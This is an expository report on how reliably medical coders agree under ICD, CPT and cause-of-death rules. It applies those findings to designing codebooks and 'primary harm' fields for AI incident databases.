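The agreement figures come from an exam of 25 case summaries and diagnostic statements that followed a two-day online course. The researchers analysed the answers of one randomly chosen coder from each of 58 hospitals. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.79. The coders' answers matched the key 82.9% of the time when the whole combination of codes had to be right, and 92.2% when only the stem code did. On the hardest case, 15.5% of the coders gave the complete answer.

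Much of the disagreement came from combining codes. Alpha was 0.85 for the seven cases that needed no combination and 0.76 for the other 18. One of the 18 was a patient with hearing loss from a normal dose of the antibiotic gentamicin. Coders had to record the harm, its cause and how the cause led to the harm. Of the 58 coders, 47 identified the harm correctly, but 17 of those 47 left out or mistook one of the other two parts. Some AI incident forms also have separate questions about the harm, the system involved and how it failed. Scoring each part separately would show where annotators disagree.

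An alpha of 0.79 is just below the usual standard. *Mapping the terminology of the early rescue chain*, a 2026 protocol for matching emergency-care terms to ICD-11, treats 0.80 or above as satisfactory and 0.67 to 0.80 as tentative. The Chinese study also cites earlier work by Eisele, in which alpha for ICD-11 was 0.67 when only the first four characters of each code counted and 0.25 when all the characters counted.

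*Coding Diagnoses from the Electronic Death Certificate with the 11th Revision* (Stausberg and Vogel, 2024) describes the reliability of ICD-11 coding as surprisingly high, and substantially higher than that of ICD-10. The Chinese exam supports that view only weakly, because its coders came from leading hospitals and worked on prepared cases. Its researchers expect that results on real records could differ. A fair comparison would have the same coders apply both versions to the same records.

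### Why the figures differ so much

*Measuring Diagnoses* (O'Malley, Cook and colleagues, 2005) cites error rates of 20% to 80% in studies from the 1970s and 0% to 70% in studies from the 1990s. It attributes most of this inconsistency to the studies' methods, including how many digits of each code the researchers compared and which conditions they examined.

The table shows the effect of the level of detail. The figures for hospital patients are for the main or principal diagnosis.

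| Cases and coders | Chapters or broad groups | Three characters | Four characters or full code |
|---|---|---|---|
| German discharge letters, coding specialists | 80.8% | – | 46.8% |
| German discharge letters, medical managers | 78.3% | – | 29.2% |
| US hospital records, 1985 | – | 78.2% | – |
| Hospital records in Victoria | – | about 86% | 80.3% |
| Canadian emergency visits | – | 86.5% | 82.2% |
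| Deaths, two German coding offices | 78.2% | 56% | – |
| Deaths, official codes and a research team's | about 82% | about 64% | 53.9% |
| Causes of injury, review of five studies | about 85% | – | about 64% |

Agreement falls as the codes get finer in every row with more than one figure, but by very different amounts. It fell 34 percentage points between the chapter and the full code for the German specialists, but only about four between the third character and the fourth for the Canadian coders. A reader therefore can't work out the agreement on fine codes by subtracting a standard amount from the agreement on broad ones.

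The same must hold for AI harm taxonomies. If annotators reached a kappa of 0.72 on six broad harms, as the German specialists did on chapters, that would justify publishing charts of those six. But the annotators might still disagree about 40 narrower harms beneath them, so agreement on those would need a separate test.

Such a test also needs enough examples of each narrow category. The Canadian auditors found 15 fractures of the lower leg, and the hospitals had coded 13 of them the same way. That is a sensitivity of 0.87, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.60 to 0.98. If 300 randomly chosen incidents were spread evenly over 40 harms, each harm would have only seven or eight. Developers would have to search for examples of the rarer harms.

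Agreement also depends on the kind of condition. In *Comparison of ICD coding between mortality statistics and study-intern retrospective re-coding*, kappa was 0.88 for deaths from tumours and 0.69 for deaths from cardiovascular disease. O'Malley and colleagues expect codes to be most accurate when the disease has a clear definition and observable signs, the code is not new, and an experienced coder has full access to the information.

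The Swiss results suggest that leftover categories are less reliable than specific ones. Kappa was 0.97 for high blood pressure and 0.99 for disorders of blood fats such as cholesterol, but only 0.74 for "other diseases of the musculoskeletal system and connective tissue" and 0.75 for "other diseases of the respiratory system". A coder can use an "other" category correctly only after ruling out every specific category beside it. In Frese and colleagues' study, the chapter for general and unspecified problems was also among the least reliable, with a kappa of 0.47 for new problems. Most harm taxonomies will need an "other" category for cases that nobody foresaw, so its score is worth checking separately.

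According to Paleczny and colleagues, codes for hand and wrist injuries picked up, on average, 96% of the cases that a chart review or a doctor's diagnosis had identified, while codes for self-harm picked up only 35.5%. This may be partly because self-harm involves a judgement about intent, which a record may not mention. Intent can't be the whole explanation, because codes for spinal cord injuries picked up only 36.4%. But categories such as "malicious use" of an AI system also require a judgement about intent, so it would be unwise to assume that they work as well as categories for visible damage.

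The quality of the record also affects agreement. *Limitations of pulmonary embolism ICD-10 codes in emergency department administrative data*, a study of codes for blood clots in the lung, attributes the largest share of coding errors to ambiguous notes by doctors. Stausberg and Vogel found that detail was often missing when they coded 433 diagnosis texts from 200 German death certificates. Of the stem codes they used, 45.7% were "not otherwise specified", and 191 of the certificates had at least one such code. ICD-11 required a further code for the underlying cause for 83 of the texts, but 77 of these did not state the cause. In more than half of those cases, the cause appeared on another line of the same certificate. A coder who reads line by line will miss it, while one who reads the whole certificate may find it, so the two can disagree even if both read the text correctly.

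The last influence is whether the second person can see the first code. None of these studies had the same coders work both with and without it, so the size of the effect is unknown. *Accuracy and Usability of Emergency Department Diagnostic Codes* (Tran, Tham and colleagues, 2026) shows that seeing the code does not guarantee agreement. An emergency physician and a research nurse graded the codes that staff in four Tasmanian emergency departments had given to 300 patients. Both saw the original code but not each other's grades. On a five-level scale, they gave the same grade in 69.3% of cases, with a kappa of 0.52. The physician called 36 codes incorrect and the nurse 12, while the nurse more often judged a code acceptable but too general. Tran and colleagues suggest that the nurse's experience of using such data for audits and research may partly explain the difference.

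Tran and colleagues then excluded the 92 cases on which the two reviewers differed and reported that 66.8% of the remaining codes were correct. Across all 300 patients, both reviewers considered the code correct for 139, or 46.3%. The same choice arises in AI, where developers often ask people to approve or reject a model's labels. Excluding the cases on which raters disagree removes many of the hardest ones, so the reported accuracy can overstate how well the model performs.

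### Errors that begin before the coder opens the record

All these studies compare how people interpreted information that someone else had already collected. O'Malley and colleagues trace the process from its beginning and divide it into two strands. The "patient trajectory" is what happens to the patient, from the first conversation at admission through the tests to the diagnosis. The "paper trail" is how the record is created and then coded. The coder becomes involved only near the end of the paper trail.

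Much can go wrong by then. The patient may not mention a symptom, or the doctor may not ask. The doctor may choose the wrong test, misread its result, leave the diagnosis out of the record, or describe it vaguely. O'Malley and colleagues cite a 1985 study of 1,829 American veterans' records in which omissions made up over 40% of the physicians' errors.

O'Malley and colleagues' main example is the transient ischaemic attack, a brief interruption of the brain's blood supply that can warn of a stroke. The symptoms resemble those of several other conditions and pass within a day, and when they wrote, no blood test or scan could confirm an attack. Doctors who assessed the same patients agreed only 57% of the time, with a kappa just over 0.40. But once a doctor has written "transient ischaemic attack" in the record, two coders can easily find the same code for it. Reabstraction would then show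 high agreement on a diagnosis that a second doctor might well have rejected.

The same illness can also receive different codes because doctors describe it differently. O'Malley and colleagues give the example of a stroke that one doctor calls an intracerebral haemorrhage and another calls a cerebrovascular accident. Both terms are correct, but they led to different codes under the ICD's ninth revision. Coders who followed each record faithfully would therefore still produce inconsistent statistics.

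Coders then add errors of their own. They can overlook a diagnosis in a long record or choose a general code where the record supports a specific one. A novice may also code a patient's kidney failure and high blood pressure separately, whereas an experienced coder checks whether the two are linked and, if so, uses the single code for the combination. Some coders also deliberately choose a better-paid code, which is called upcoding.

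Experience does not remove these differences. In the 1985 study of veterans' records that O'Malley and colleagues cite, 11 experienced coders reviewed 471 records and knew that someone would check their work. They still differed on at least one item in more than half the records. Disagreement on any single item may have been rarer, because a record contains many items. If a record had ten items and coders agreed on each one 93% of the time, they would still differ on at least one item in about half the records.

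For AI incidents, the equivalent of the patient trajectory starts with the event, followed by what the company discloses and what journalists find out. An editor then writes a summary, and annotators label it. If two annotators read the same summary, their agreement tests only the labelling. To test the summaries too, two editors could write separate ones from the same sources, with a different annotator labelling each. If the labels then differed much more often than when both annotators shared one summary, the extra disagreement would come from the summaries rather than the codebook, and the project would do better to work on how its editors choose and report the facts.

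## Does a longer coding manual make coders agree more?

No published study seems to have tested whether a longer manual alone makes coders agree more. A direct test would have two groups code the same records with the same set of codes, one using a short manual and the other a long one, and compare agreement within each group. Existing studies either changed something else along with the manual's length or measured agreement under a single manual. They suggest that adding codes lowers agreement on exact codes and that showing coders how others handled similar cases probably raises it. The effect of adding rules is unclear.

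### What a thick manual contains

The American guidelines that CMS and NCHS issued for October 2026 are 121 pages long and have four sections. Section I covers the conventions of the ICD-10-CM, such as how to read "and" and "with", followed by general rules and rules for each chapter. Section II covers choosing the principal diagnosis, Section III reporting other diagnoses, and Section IV outpatient care. Coders need to review all four to understand the rules fully.

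The conventions and general rules take up about a dozen pages. The chapter rules are much longer overall, and their length varies widely by chapter. Infectious diseases get about 13 pages, including roughly four each on sepsis and coronavirus infections. The chapters on blood, ear and digestive diseases have no rules, only a line reserving space for future ones.

With so many instructions, some may conflict, so the manual needs an order of precedence. In the United States, the instructions in the classification itself override the guidelines. Germany's coding manual, the *Deutsche Kodierrichtlinien* (2025), instead overrides the ICD's own notes on usage. InEK, the institute that runs the country's hospital payment system, publishes the manual.

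Four organisations must approve the American coding guidelines: the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services, the National Center for Health Statistics, the American Hospital Association and the American Health Information Management Association. The October 2026 edition marks the items that have moved since the April 2026 version, so coders had to check for changes within the year.

The AHA also publishes *Coding Clinic*, a quarterly newsletter that answers coders' questions. According to the AHA (2025), the issue for the last quarter of 2025 was 100 pages long and had ten questions and answers, on topics such as diabetes in remission and poisoning with the sedative xylazine. It also covered that year's 487 new diagnosis codes, 38 revisions and 28 deletions, along with changes to the guidelines, including one about the meaning of commas in the Alphabetic Index.

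A manual can therefore grow by adding categories, rules about existing categories, or answers about particular cases.

### More categories

The German coding specialists agreed on the chapter of the principal diagnosis much more often than on its full code. Each code added within a category gives coders another way to disagree, even if they still agree on the category.

Some added codes don't correspond to a medical distinction. *Web-Based Information Infrastructure Increases the Interrater Reliability of Medical Coders* (Varghese, Sandmann and Dugas, 2018) examines the Unified Medical Language System, which merges many medical vocabularies into one with over 3 million concepts. The system has separate codes for "antidementia drug" and "antidementia agents". Two coders who understand a record equally well can choose different codes, and more medical knowledge wouldn't help them agree. A harm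 taxonomy that combines several older lists could have the same problem if it kept both "privacy violation" and "loss of privacy".

### More rules for each category

Germany introduced its coding rules to make coding more uniform. According to the introduction to the 2002 edition, which InEK still reprints, hospitals can be paid fairly by payment group only if they all apply the codes in the same way, and rules help coders reach a single answer even in difficult cases.

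Stausberg and Lehmann argue that the German coding rules made coders agree less. They compared their 118 medical students with doctors who coded as part of their hospital work. The students had taken a one-hour compulsory coding class, and their instructors had pointed them to the ICD but not to the German coding rules, which then numbered 193. The students' average overlap, p(om), was 0.46 for full codes, against 0.34 for the doctors, and the 95% confidence intervals did not overlap. For chapters, it was 0.87 against 0.63. Stausberg and Lehmann conclude that the rules confuse coders by emphasising exceptions over clear principles, and they call for radical simplification.

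The comparison can't support that conclusion, because the two groups did different work. The students coded from ready-made lists of diagnoses, whereas the doctors' figures came from 244 surgical cases that had two sets of codes from an earlier comparison of paper records with a computer system. Stausberg and Lehmann note that having to interpret medical findings may cause disagreement, and that students who are given a list of diagnoses don't have to do this. They attribute the doctors' poor results mainly to the rules, the workload and a dislike of coding, but the need to interpret findings could explain the gap just as well.

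The dates also make it hard to attribute disagreements about the surgical cases to the full set of 193 coding rules. The cases were from September 2001, and Braun (2001) gave 1 January 2002 as the date the rules would become binding. The general rules had been available since April 2001, so some doctors may already have used them.

Germany later shortened its manual. According to InEK, the main aim in the first years of revision was to slim down the complex rules quickly. The 2026 table of contents lists 116 numbered rules, about 40% fewer than Stausberg and Lehmann counted. No study seems to have compared agreement before and after the manual was shortened. The effect of the rules would also be difficult to isolate, because the codes and payment groups changed over the same years.

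Better evidence on rules comes from the codes that American doctors use to bill for office visits. These codes rate how much work a visit involved. They have only a few levels for new patients and a few for returning ones, so disagreement can't come from having thousands of codes to choose from. But the rules for choosing a level were complicated when researchers studied them around 2000. Coders had to separately grade the patient's history, the physical examination and the difficulty of the medical decisions.

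King, Lipsky and Sharp (2000), in *Current Procedural Terminology Coding*, sent six invented visit notes to five expert coders, who each had at least 12 years' experience and had taught coding. All five chose the same level for only one note. They split four to one on four notes and three to two on the last, so two experts picked at random would agree about 63% of the time. No two experts were more than one level apart on any note.

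The experts' reasons differed more than their codes did. The table shows how they graded the note on which they all agreed.

| Expert | History | Examination | Medical decisions | Final code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Expanded | Expanded | Straightforward | 99202 |
| 2 | Comprehensive | Expanded | Moderate complexity | 99202 |
| 3 | Problem-focused | Expanded | Straightforward | 99202 |
| 4 | Expanded | Problem-focused | Moderate complexity | 99202 |
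| 5 | Comprehensive | Expanded | Moderate complexity | 99202 |

The experts used both ends of the scale for the same note, since "problem-focused" was the lowest of the four grades for history and "comprehensive" the highest. King and colleagues suggest that even experts may judge the intensity of a visit as a whole. If so, the experts agreed on this note because they had a similar sense of what such a visit is worth, and the detailed rules contributed little.

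The study was a small pilot. The experts could use either of two official sets of guidelines, which differed only in how to grade the examination, but they also disagreed about history and medical decisions. King and colleagues point to rules that required judgement. For example, a coder had to decide whether a complaint was "self-limited or minor" or a new problem that needed no further tests, which affected the grade for medical decisions.

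King, Sharp and Lipsky's follow-up study, *Accuracy of CPT evaluation and management coding by family physicians* (2001), found that family doctors chose the experts' code for 52% of notes on returning patients and 17% of notes on new ones. The researchers think complex guidelines and limited training are the likely causes of the disagreement, but they didn't test simpler guidelines.

*Variability in Code Selection Using the 1995 and 1998 HCFA Documentation Guidelines* (Zuber, Rhody and colleagues, 2000) is the closest study to a direct test. A senior family doctor, a trainee doctor and a professional coder each reviewed the same 1,069 patient charts under the 1995 guidelines and under a 1998 draft. All three chose the same level for 31.0% of charts under the 1995 guidelines and for 44.3% under the draft.

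The draft was simpler in some ways. It had three grades for medical decisions instead of four. Reviewers set the grade by rating three aspects of the decisions. Under the draft, the highest of the three ratings determined the grade, whereas the 1995 guidelines required at least two aspects to reach it.

This is some evidence for simpler rules, though part of the gain may be an artefact. With fewer grades, reviewers agree more often by chance, and Zuber and colleagues report raw agreement, not kappa. The draft also changed how reviewers counted the items in an examination, and the share of examinations graded "detailed" fell from 68.6% to 2%. With so few examinations able to reach that grade, reviewers rarely had to decide whether one did. Even so, all three reviewers agreed on fewer than half the charts.

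Peng and colleagues want stricter rules, at least for unspecified codes. They argue that labels such as "unspecified" and "not elsewhere classified" leave coders too much freedom, and that this is partly why Canadian coders gave different codes to the same condition. A rule could plausibly help here, because if a note contains only "chest pain", it matters little whether coders use "chest pain, unspecified" or "other chest pain", as long as they all use the same one.

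But Peng and colleagues did not test such a rule, and they found that agreement varied widely from one hospital to another even though the hospital coders and the auditors all followed the same Canadian guidelines. Peng and colleagues suggest that hospitals may differ in how they treat patients, what they require doctors to write down and how they manage coding. A rule for chest pain can't help if the doctor's note is unclear.

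A new rule therefore seems most useful when it settles an arbitrary choice and coders can apply it without much judgement. The rule about "self-limited or minor" problems instead gave coders another thing to disagree about.

### Training coders to use the rules

Rules can also fail because coders don't know them well. The evidence that training fixes this is weak. *Evaluating the effect of an in-service training workshop on ICD-10 coding instructions* (Paydar and Asadi, 2021) studied a workshop for 45 hospital coders on the rules for pregnancy and childbirth. It used a questionnaire that covered the coders' reactions to the course, but coders can like a course and still disagree on codes afterwards.

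Psychologists have measured agreement before and after training coders to use a taxonomy of techniques for changing people's behaviour, such as feedback and rewards. In *Applying the behaviour change technique (BCT) taxonomy v1*, trainees' average agreement on 12 techniques rose from 0.39 to 0.50, but the increase was not statistically significant. The measure is a version of kappa that sets chance agreement at 50%, so raw agreement rose from about 70% to 75%. Trainees agreed significantly less often on "social support (unspecified)" after the training.

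Another option is to train the people who write the descriptions that coders read. *Reporting behaviour change interventions* found in one study that coders agreed more on descriptions by writers who had learned the taxonomy. The next study compared descriptions by the same writers before and after training and found no significant difference. The hospital equivalent would be teaching doctors which details coders need.

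### More decided cases

A coder can also look up how others coded a similar case. Varghese and colleagues tested a tool for this with six final-year medical students, whom they describe as medical experts although none had used the Unified Medical Language System before. Three students coded free-text conditions for entering clinical trials, and the other three coded items from structured forms that German hospitals fill in for quality checks. The study covered 602 items in all.

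In the first phase, the students had a 15-minute introduction and an ordinary search page for the vocabulary. Each then received an hour of individual training and access to a tool that searches more than 300,000 items coded by earlier users. The tool suggests codes according to how often those users chose them for the same or similar text. Students could ignore the suggestions. Varghese and colleagues counted a match only if two students gave an item exactly the same set of codes.

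| | Free text, before | Free text, after | Structured forms, before | Structured forms, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.19 | 0.43 | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| 95% confidence interval | 0.14–0.24 | 0.37–0.50 | 0.43–0.57 | 0.55–0.69 |
| Items to which every coder gave a single code | 20 of 142 | 67 of 150 | 102 of 159 | 116 of 151 |

Agreement on free text more than doubled, and the students took no longer per item than before. The bottom row helps explain the gain. An item such as "Patient has an allergy to Amoxicillin" needs two codes, one for the allergy and one for the drug, and coders can combine codes in many ways. After the change, alpha for free text was 0.78 on items that every coder had given a single code and only 0.16 on the rest, barely up from 0.12. Most of the improvement therefore seems to have come from students using single codes more often, not from agreeing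 better on combinations.

The tool may not account for all of the improvement. The study had no control group, and the students received the tool, the training and several days of practice together. They also coded different forms in the two phases. Varghese and colleagues matched the forms by disease, but the later ones may still have been easier to code with single codes. For structured forms, the before and after confidence intervals overlap slightly, so that gain is less certain.

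Varghese and colleagues also didn't check whether the codes were correct, because they regarded the coders as experts and considered checking pointless. A tool that recommends popular codes can spread a common mistake and still increase agreement.

*Coding Clinic* has a safeguard against this, because its answers come from an editorial office rather than a count of what coders usually do. The German manual has had a similar safeguard since 2021, an appendix of rulings by a national arbitration committee on disputed coding and billing questions. Both collections are much smaller than the database of 300,000 coded items, and nobody seems to have measured whether either makes coders agree more.

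### A searchable record for AI harms

For an AI codebook, a searchable record of past decisions may improve agreement more than further definitions would. For example, a threat against one person that insults their religion seems to fit both "hate/threatening" and "harassment/threatening". The codebook could specify that the hate label requires hostility towards a whole group, but annotators would then have to judge whether an insult to one believer expresses such hostility. If they could instead find several similar threats that the project had already labelled as hate, they could follow those decisions.

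Incident databases could build such a record more easily than hospitals, because their cases come from public documents, while patient records are confidential. The nearly 300 incidents that CSET annotated would be a good start. Each entry should give the facts, the labels, the reason for the labels and the codebook version used. Annotators need the reason because no two incidents are identical. If an earlier case involved a hiring tool that exposed applicants' files, an annotator needs to know why it was labelled a privacy harm before deciding whether a new case is similar enough to get the same label.

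An experienced reviewer should approve entries before other annotators can see them, or an early mistake could become standard practice. The project should measure agreement on incidents that are not in the record. Otherwise two annotators could agree by looking up the same answer rather than judging the incidents themselves.

AI projects could also run the experiment that medical coding lacks. They could randomly assign annotators to three groups. The first would get short definitions, the second would get the same definitions with many more rules, and the third would get the short definitions with a searchable record. All the annotators would label the same incidents independently. Labeling short summaries like those in the AI Incident Database would take far less time than recoding hospital records, and the results would show whether the extra rules are worth writing.

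## Why do coders disagree about which code comes first?

A coder has to compare the patient's diagnoses to choose the first code, but the record often doesn't show which one mattered most. The official rules also sometimes allow more than one answer. In a large Canadian study, coders disagreed about the main diagnosis in roughly a quarter of hospital stays. In about half of those stays, they put different conditions first, and in the rest they put the same condition first but gave it different codes.

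### The American definition

CMS and NCHS define the principal diagnosis as the condition that, "after study", proves to be "chiefly responsible for occasioning the admission". They take this wording from a 1985 federal data standard.

"After study" means coders go by what the doctors knew at the end of the stay. If a patient arrives with chest pain and tests reveal a heart attack, the heart attack is coded first. Coders can't list a symptom as the principal diagnosis once a doctor has established a definite diagnosis that explains it. If the doctor is still uncertain at discharge and writes "probable pneumonia", the hospital's coder codes it as pneumonia.

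"Occasioning the admission" means the choice depends on why the patient came into hospital, not on what happened afterwards. If the patient with the heart attack has a stroke three days later, the heart attack is still the principal diagnosis, even if the stroke accounts for most of the stay. If a patient comes in for an operation and the surgeon has to cancel it, the principal diagnosis is still the condition that brought the patient in.

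"Chiefly responsible" is the hardest part to apply because the coder has to weigh conditions against each other, using the circumstances of the admission, the tests and the treatment. The guidelines don't specify how much weight to give each of these.

### Two correct answers for one patient

The patient with pneumonia and heart failure had both conditions on arrival, and doctors treated both from the first day. The phrase "after study" doesn't help the coder choose between them, because the doctors confirmed both. "Occasioning the admission" doesn't help either, because each condition could explain why a breathless patient was admitted. The coder therefore has to compare how much treatment each condition needed. If the patient needed several days of intravenous antibiotics but only a small change in heart medication, pneumonia is probably the principal diagnosis.

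Two or more diagnoses may meet the definition equally, as when the conditions needed about the same care. If no other instruction determines the order, CMS and NCHS let the coder put any of them first. They have similar rules for closely related conditions, such as two diseases in the same chapter, and for cases where the doctor wrote that the patient has either one disease or another.

So one coder can list pneumonia first while another lists heart failure first, and both can be right. If two coders chose at random, they would agree half the time, and a reabstraction study would count the other half as disagreements even though neither coder had made a mistake. The rule also lets a hospital choose whichever order pays better.

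CMS and NCHS describe equal diagnoses as unusual, but coders can also disagree about whether two diagnoses are equal. One coder may judge them equal while another thinks the antibiotics clearly make pneumonia the main reason for the stay.

### Reason for admission or use of resources

Countries define the main condition differently. *International variation in the definition of 'main condition' in ICD-coded health data* (Quan, Moskal and colleagues, 2014) reports surveys covering 30 countries. Seventeen, including the United States, Australia and Germany, defined it as the reason for admission. The other 13, including Canada, Italy and Japan, defined it as the condition that used the most hospital resources. Quebec, unlike the rest of Canada, used the reason for admission.

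Even people who worked with these data were not always sure which definition their country used. Thirteen countries had more than one respondent, and in six of those, including Germany and Sweden, the respondents gave inconsistent answers.

The choice of definition can change which condition is coded as the main one. Quan, Steinum and colleagues (2025), in *Coding mechanisms for main condition in ICD-11*, describe a patient who comes in with upper abdominal pain caused by a heart attack. Three days later the patient has a stroke and stays in hospital for another month. An American coder would put the heart attack first, while a Canadian coder would put the stroke first. A country most interested in how patients first present would put the abdominal pain first.

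A researcher who looks for heart attacks among Canadian main conditions would miss this patient. The search would tend to miss the patients who had the most serious complications, so outcomes after a heart attack would look better than they are. The definition also moves a case like this from a payment group for heart disease to one for diseases of the nervous system.

For ICD-11, the WHO defined the main condition as the reason for admission, as established at the end of the stay. Coders can use additional codes to mark the condition that used the most resources and the initial reason for admission, so they could record all three facts about this patient without deciding which was the most important. This means extra work for coders, and as of July 2025 no country was recording the main condition under both definitions.

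A clear definition still needs a rule for breaking ties. Under the South African rules that Quan and colleagues quote in their 2014 article, a coder with several candidate conditions chooses the most severe or life-threatening one. If that isn't clear, the coder chooses the one that used the most resources, and if that isn't clear, the one the responsible doctor wrote down first. The last step is medically arbitrary, but it leads two coders with the same record to the same answer.

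A working group in the WHO's network proposed different rules. Coders would start with the reason for admission and, if there were several, choose the one that used the most resources. But a condition that arose in hospital would become the main condition if it used more resources than any reason for admission and was not a consequence of one. For the patient with the stroke, the coder would need to know whether the heart attack had caused it, which doctors are often unsure of. Quan and colleagues wanted a test in which coders recoded the same records under the proposed rules.

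*Field testing a new ICD coding system* compared the ICD-11 codes for 2,018 main conditions with their codes in the Canadian version of ICD-10. The codes matched completely for 69.5% of the conditions and partly for another 16.8%. But the main conditions were chosen using the Canadian version's definition, so these results don't show whether coders using ICD-11's new definition would choose the same ones.

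### What happened when Ontario recoded 14,500 stays

The best evidence on code order comes from Ontario, where the Canadian Institute for Health Information (CIHI, 2006) worked with the provincial health ministry and a consulting firm to recode about 14,500 stays at 18 hospital sites. Half the stays were from the financial year 2002–2003 and half from 2003–2004, the first two years in which these hospitals used ICD-10. Experienced coders did the recoding after a week of training for the study.

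Coders in Ontario had to choose a "most responsible diagnosis", the condition that accounted for most of the length of stay or the greatest use of resources. They also had to mark whether each of the other diagnoses was significant, that is, whether it had affected the length of stay or the resources the patient needed.

The reabstractor and the hospital gave the same code for the most responsible diagnosis in about 73% of stays. According to CIHI's counts, both coders put the same condition first in about 87% of stays, though they sometimes gave it different codes. In about 96%, the hospital's first condition appeared somewhere on the reabstractor's list. So in roughly one stay in ten, both coders found the hospital's main condition but the reabstractor ranked something else above it.

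Reabstractors recorded a reason whenever they moved a condition out of first place. For the 2002–2003 stays, they attributed about half of these changes to the patient's chart, for example because it was incomplete or contradictory, or because they interpreted it differently from the original coder. They attributed only about a fifth to a failure to follow the coding standards or codebook, so better ordering rules alone would probably not have prevented most of the changes.

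Some hospital coders also broke clear rules. Canadian standards required coders to put chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a long-term lung disease, before pneumonia when a patient had both, but some coders put pneumonia first. Palliative care had no national standard, and reabstractors sometimes moved it into first place and sometimes out of it. When the order is fixed, a reviewer can at least identify one of the two answers as a mistake.

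Coders had even more trouble deciding which of the other diagnoses were significant. Of the conditions that either the hospital or the reabstractor considered significant, both considered only 62% significant in the first year and 67% in the second. They often agreed that the patient had the condition but disagreed about whether it had affected the stay.

Recoding moved 14% of stays to a different payment group in the first year and 16% in the second. Not all of these changes came from code order, because the groups also depend on other diagnoses and procedures. Only about 5% of stays moved to a different major category, such as from diseases of the lungs to diseases of the heart.

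Two reabstractors independently coded about 800 of the stays. Excluding births and newborns, they agreed on the code for the most responsible diagnosis in 83% of stays in the first year and 89% in the second. With the same exclusions, hospitals and reabstractors agreed in about 71% of stays in both years. The shared training may have helped the reabstractors agree, but CIHI had also selected them carefully, and some hospital coders had worked from charts that were still incomplete.

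The two reabstractors agreed much less often on significance, for 61% of conditions in the first year and 68% in the second. CIHI concluded that even they did not clearly understand how to apply the concept, and recommended reviewing it.

### Would it help to drop the main label?

A database could avoid disagreements about order by listing every diagnosis without choosing a principal one. Users could also find more cases by searching the whole list. One comparison of hospital records with causes of death covered 53,605 deaths. The cause of death was the principal diagnosis for 50% of them, but was somewhere among the diagnoses for 83%.

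| Cause of death | Listed as principal diagnosis | Listed anywhere |
|---|---|---|
| Lung cancer | 62% | 92% |
| Heart failure | 52% | 79% |
| Pneumonia | 36% | 80% |
| Diabetes | 13% | 78% |

Some of these differences aren't coding errors. If someone with diabetes comes into hospital with a heart attack, the heart attack is correctly the principal diagnosis, even if the death certificate gives diabetes as the underlying cause.

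Dropping the main label isn't a complete solution. In the German experiment by Stausberg and colleagues, the medical managers agreed less on the whole list of codes (an average overlap of 0.21) than on the first code (0.29).

The Ontario results suggest that coders disagree more about which minor conditions to list than about which condition is the main one. An AI incident database that removed its "primary harm" field would therefore still need a rule about which harms are important enough to record. For example, if an article mentions that rejected job applicants felt distressed, one annotator may add "psychological harm" and another may consider the distress too minor.

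### How one cause is chosen for each death

Cause-of-death statistics have the strictest rules for choosing one condition. The WHO defines the underlying cause of death as whichever disease or injury set off the chain of illness that ended in the death. For a death from an accident or violence, the underlying cause is the circumstances that produced the fatal injury. The WHO chose this criterion because the statistics are meant to help prevent deaths, which public health measures do by breaking the chain of events.

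On the international death certificate, the doctor writes the immediate cause of death on the top line, what led to it on the lines below, and other contributing conditions in a separate part. In one of the WHO's examples, the top line is pneumonia, the next is a hip fracture, and the lowest is "tripped on carpet", which is the starting point.

Many certificates are less orderly, so WHO's *ICD-11 Reference Guide* has eight steps for finding the starting point and four more for checking whether another condition should replace it. If the certificate lists only one cause, the coder takes that. Otherwise, the coder checks whether the first condition on the lowest line could have caused everything above it. If not, the coder looks for the first-mentioned sequence of causes that ends in the immediate cause, and takes the condition that started it. If there is no such sequence, the coder provisionally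 chooses the immediate cause. Later steps deal with vague conditions, conditions unlikely to cause death, and cases where another condition on the certificate was the obvious cause.

These steps still require the coder to judge what could have caused what, though they don't tell the coder to pick either one, as the American rule for principal diagnoses does. In *Reliability of coding causes of death with ICD-10 in Germany*, the two German offices, using the similar rules of ICD-10, agreed on only 56% of three-character codes and 46% of four-character codes.

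One certificate in the German study listed pneumonia, caused by a stroke and heart failure, with heart muscle disease from poor blood supply on the lowest line. The first office chose the heart muscle disease, which is correct if that disease could have caused everything above it. The second office chose the stroke, which started the first sequence listed, and apparently did not accept that the heart muscle disease could have caused the rest.

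On another certificate, the lowest line listed chronic obstructive pulmonary disease and prostate cancer that had spread. The second office chose the lung disease, which came first on the line. The first office chose the cancer, using a rule that applies when the selected condition is an obvious consequence of another. The researchers thought the first office might be right but could not be sure without the patient's full medical history.

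The two offices agreed more closely on totals than on individual deaths. One attributed 158 deaths to diseases of the circulatory system and the other 153, but they agreed on only 126 of them. The totals were similar because disagreements in one direction largely offset those in the other. An AI incident database could likewise publish a fairly stable chart of primary harms even if its annotators often disagreed about particular incidents.

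Software can remove part of the disagreement. Some national statistical offices use programs such as Iris, which apply the selection rules automatically. Two offices that enter the same codes in the same arrangement into the same version of the program get the same underlying cause. They no longer have to judge whether one condition can cause another, because the program has a fixed answer. They would then agree on the certificate with the stroke, but the cause they agree on might be wrong for that patient.

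The German study cites American research that found about 90% agreement with an automated system, and an earlier German study in which seven coders reached 67.7% agreement for three-character codes. The two studies used different certificates, so software may not explain the whole difference. Software also can't supply information that the doctor left out, and many of the German certificates had few details and poor handwriting.

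### Choosing a primary harm

Anyone adding a "primary harm" field to an AI incident database should first decide what the field is for. The WHO could choose the start of the causal chain because it had a clear purpose, prevention. If a codebook's only instruction is to pick the "main" harm, each annotator has to guess the purpose, and some will choose the worst harm while others choose the most widespread one.

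The hiring tool shows how much this matters. Suppose the tool rejects 60 applicants because of their ethnic group and then sends their files to an outside recruitment site, which publishes them. Each file also names three referees, none of whom appear in another file, so the tool has exposed the details of 240 people. A stranger uses the address in one file to find an applicant and injures them.

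| Criterion | Primary harm | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| First in the causal chain | Discrimination | The tool sent out the files because it had rejected the applicants |
| Most severe | Physical injury | The attack did the most serious harm to any one person |
| Most people affected | Loss of privacy | It affected 240 people, against 60 for discrimination and one for the injury |

All three answers are reasonable, so the codebook has to name one criterion. The first harm in the causal chain suits a database meant to help developers prevent incidents, but annotators would often have to work out the chain from news articles. The German coders had trouble doing this even with certificates designed to show the chain. The number of people affected looks objective, but articles often leave it out, and ranking harms by it would put a minor leak of a million email addresses above a death.

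For a general public database, severity seems the best basis for choosing which code comes first. It highlights the incidents that most need attention, and annotators can often judge it without knowing exactly how one harm led to another. They still need a written scale. If the attack had not happened, they would have to compare losing a job opportunity with having personal details published, and their own values could easily decide the answer.

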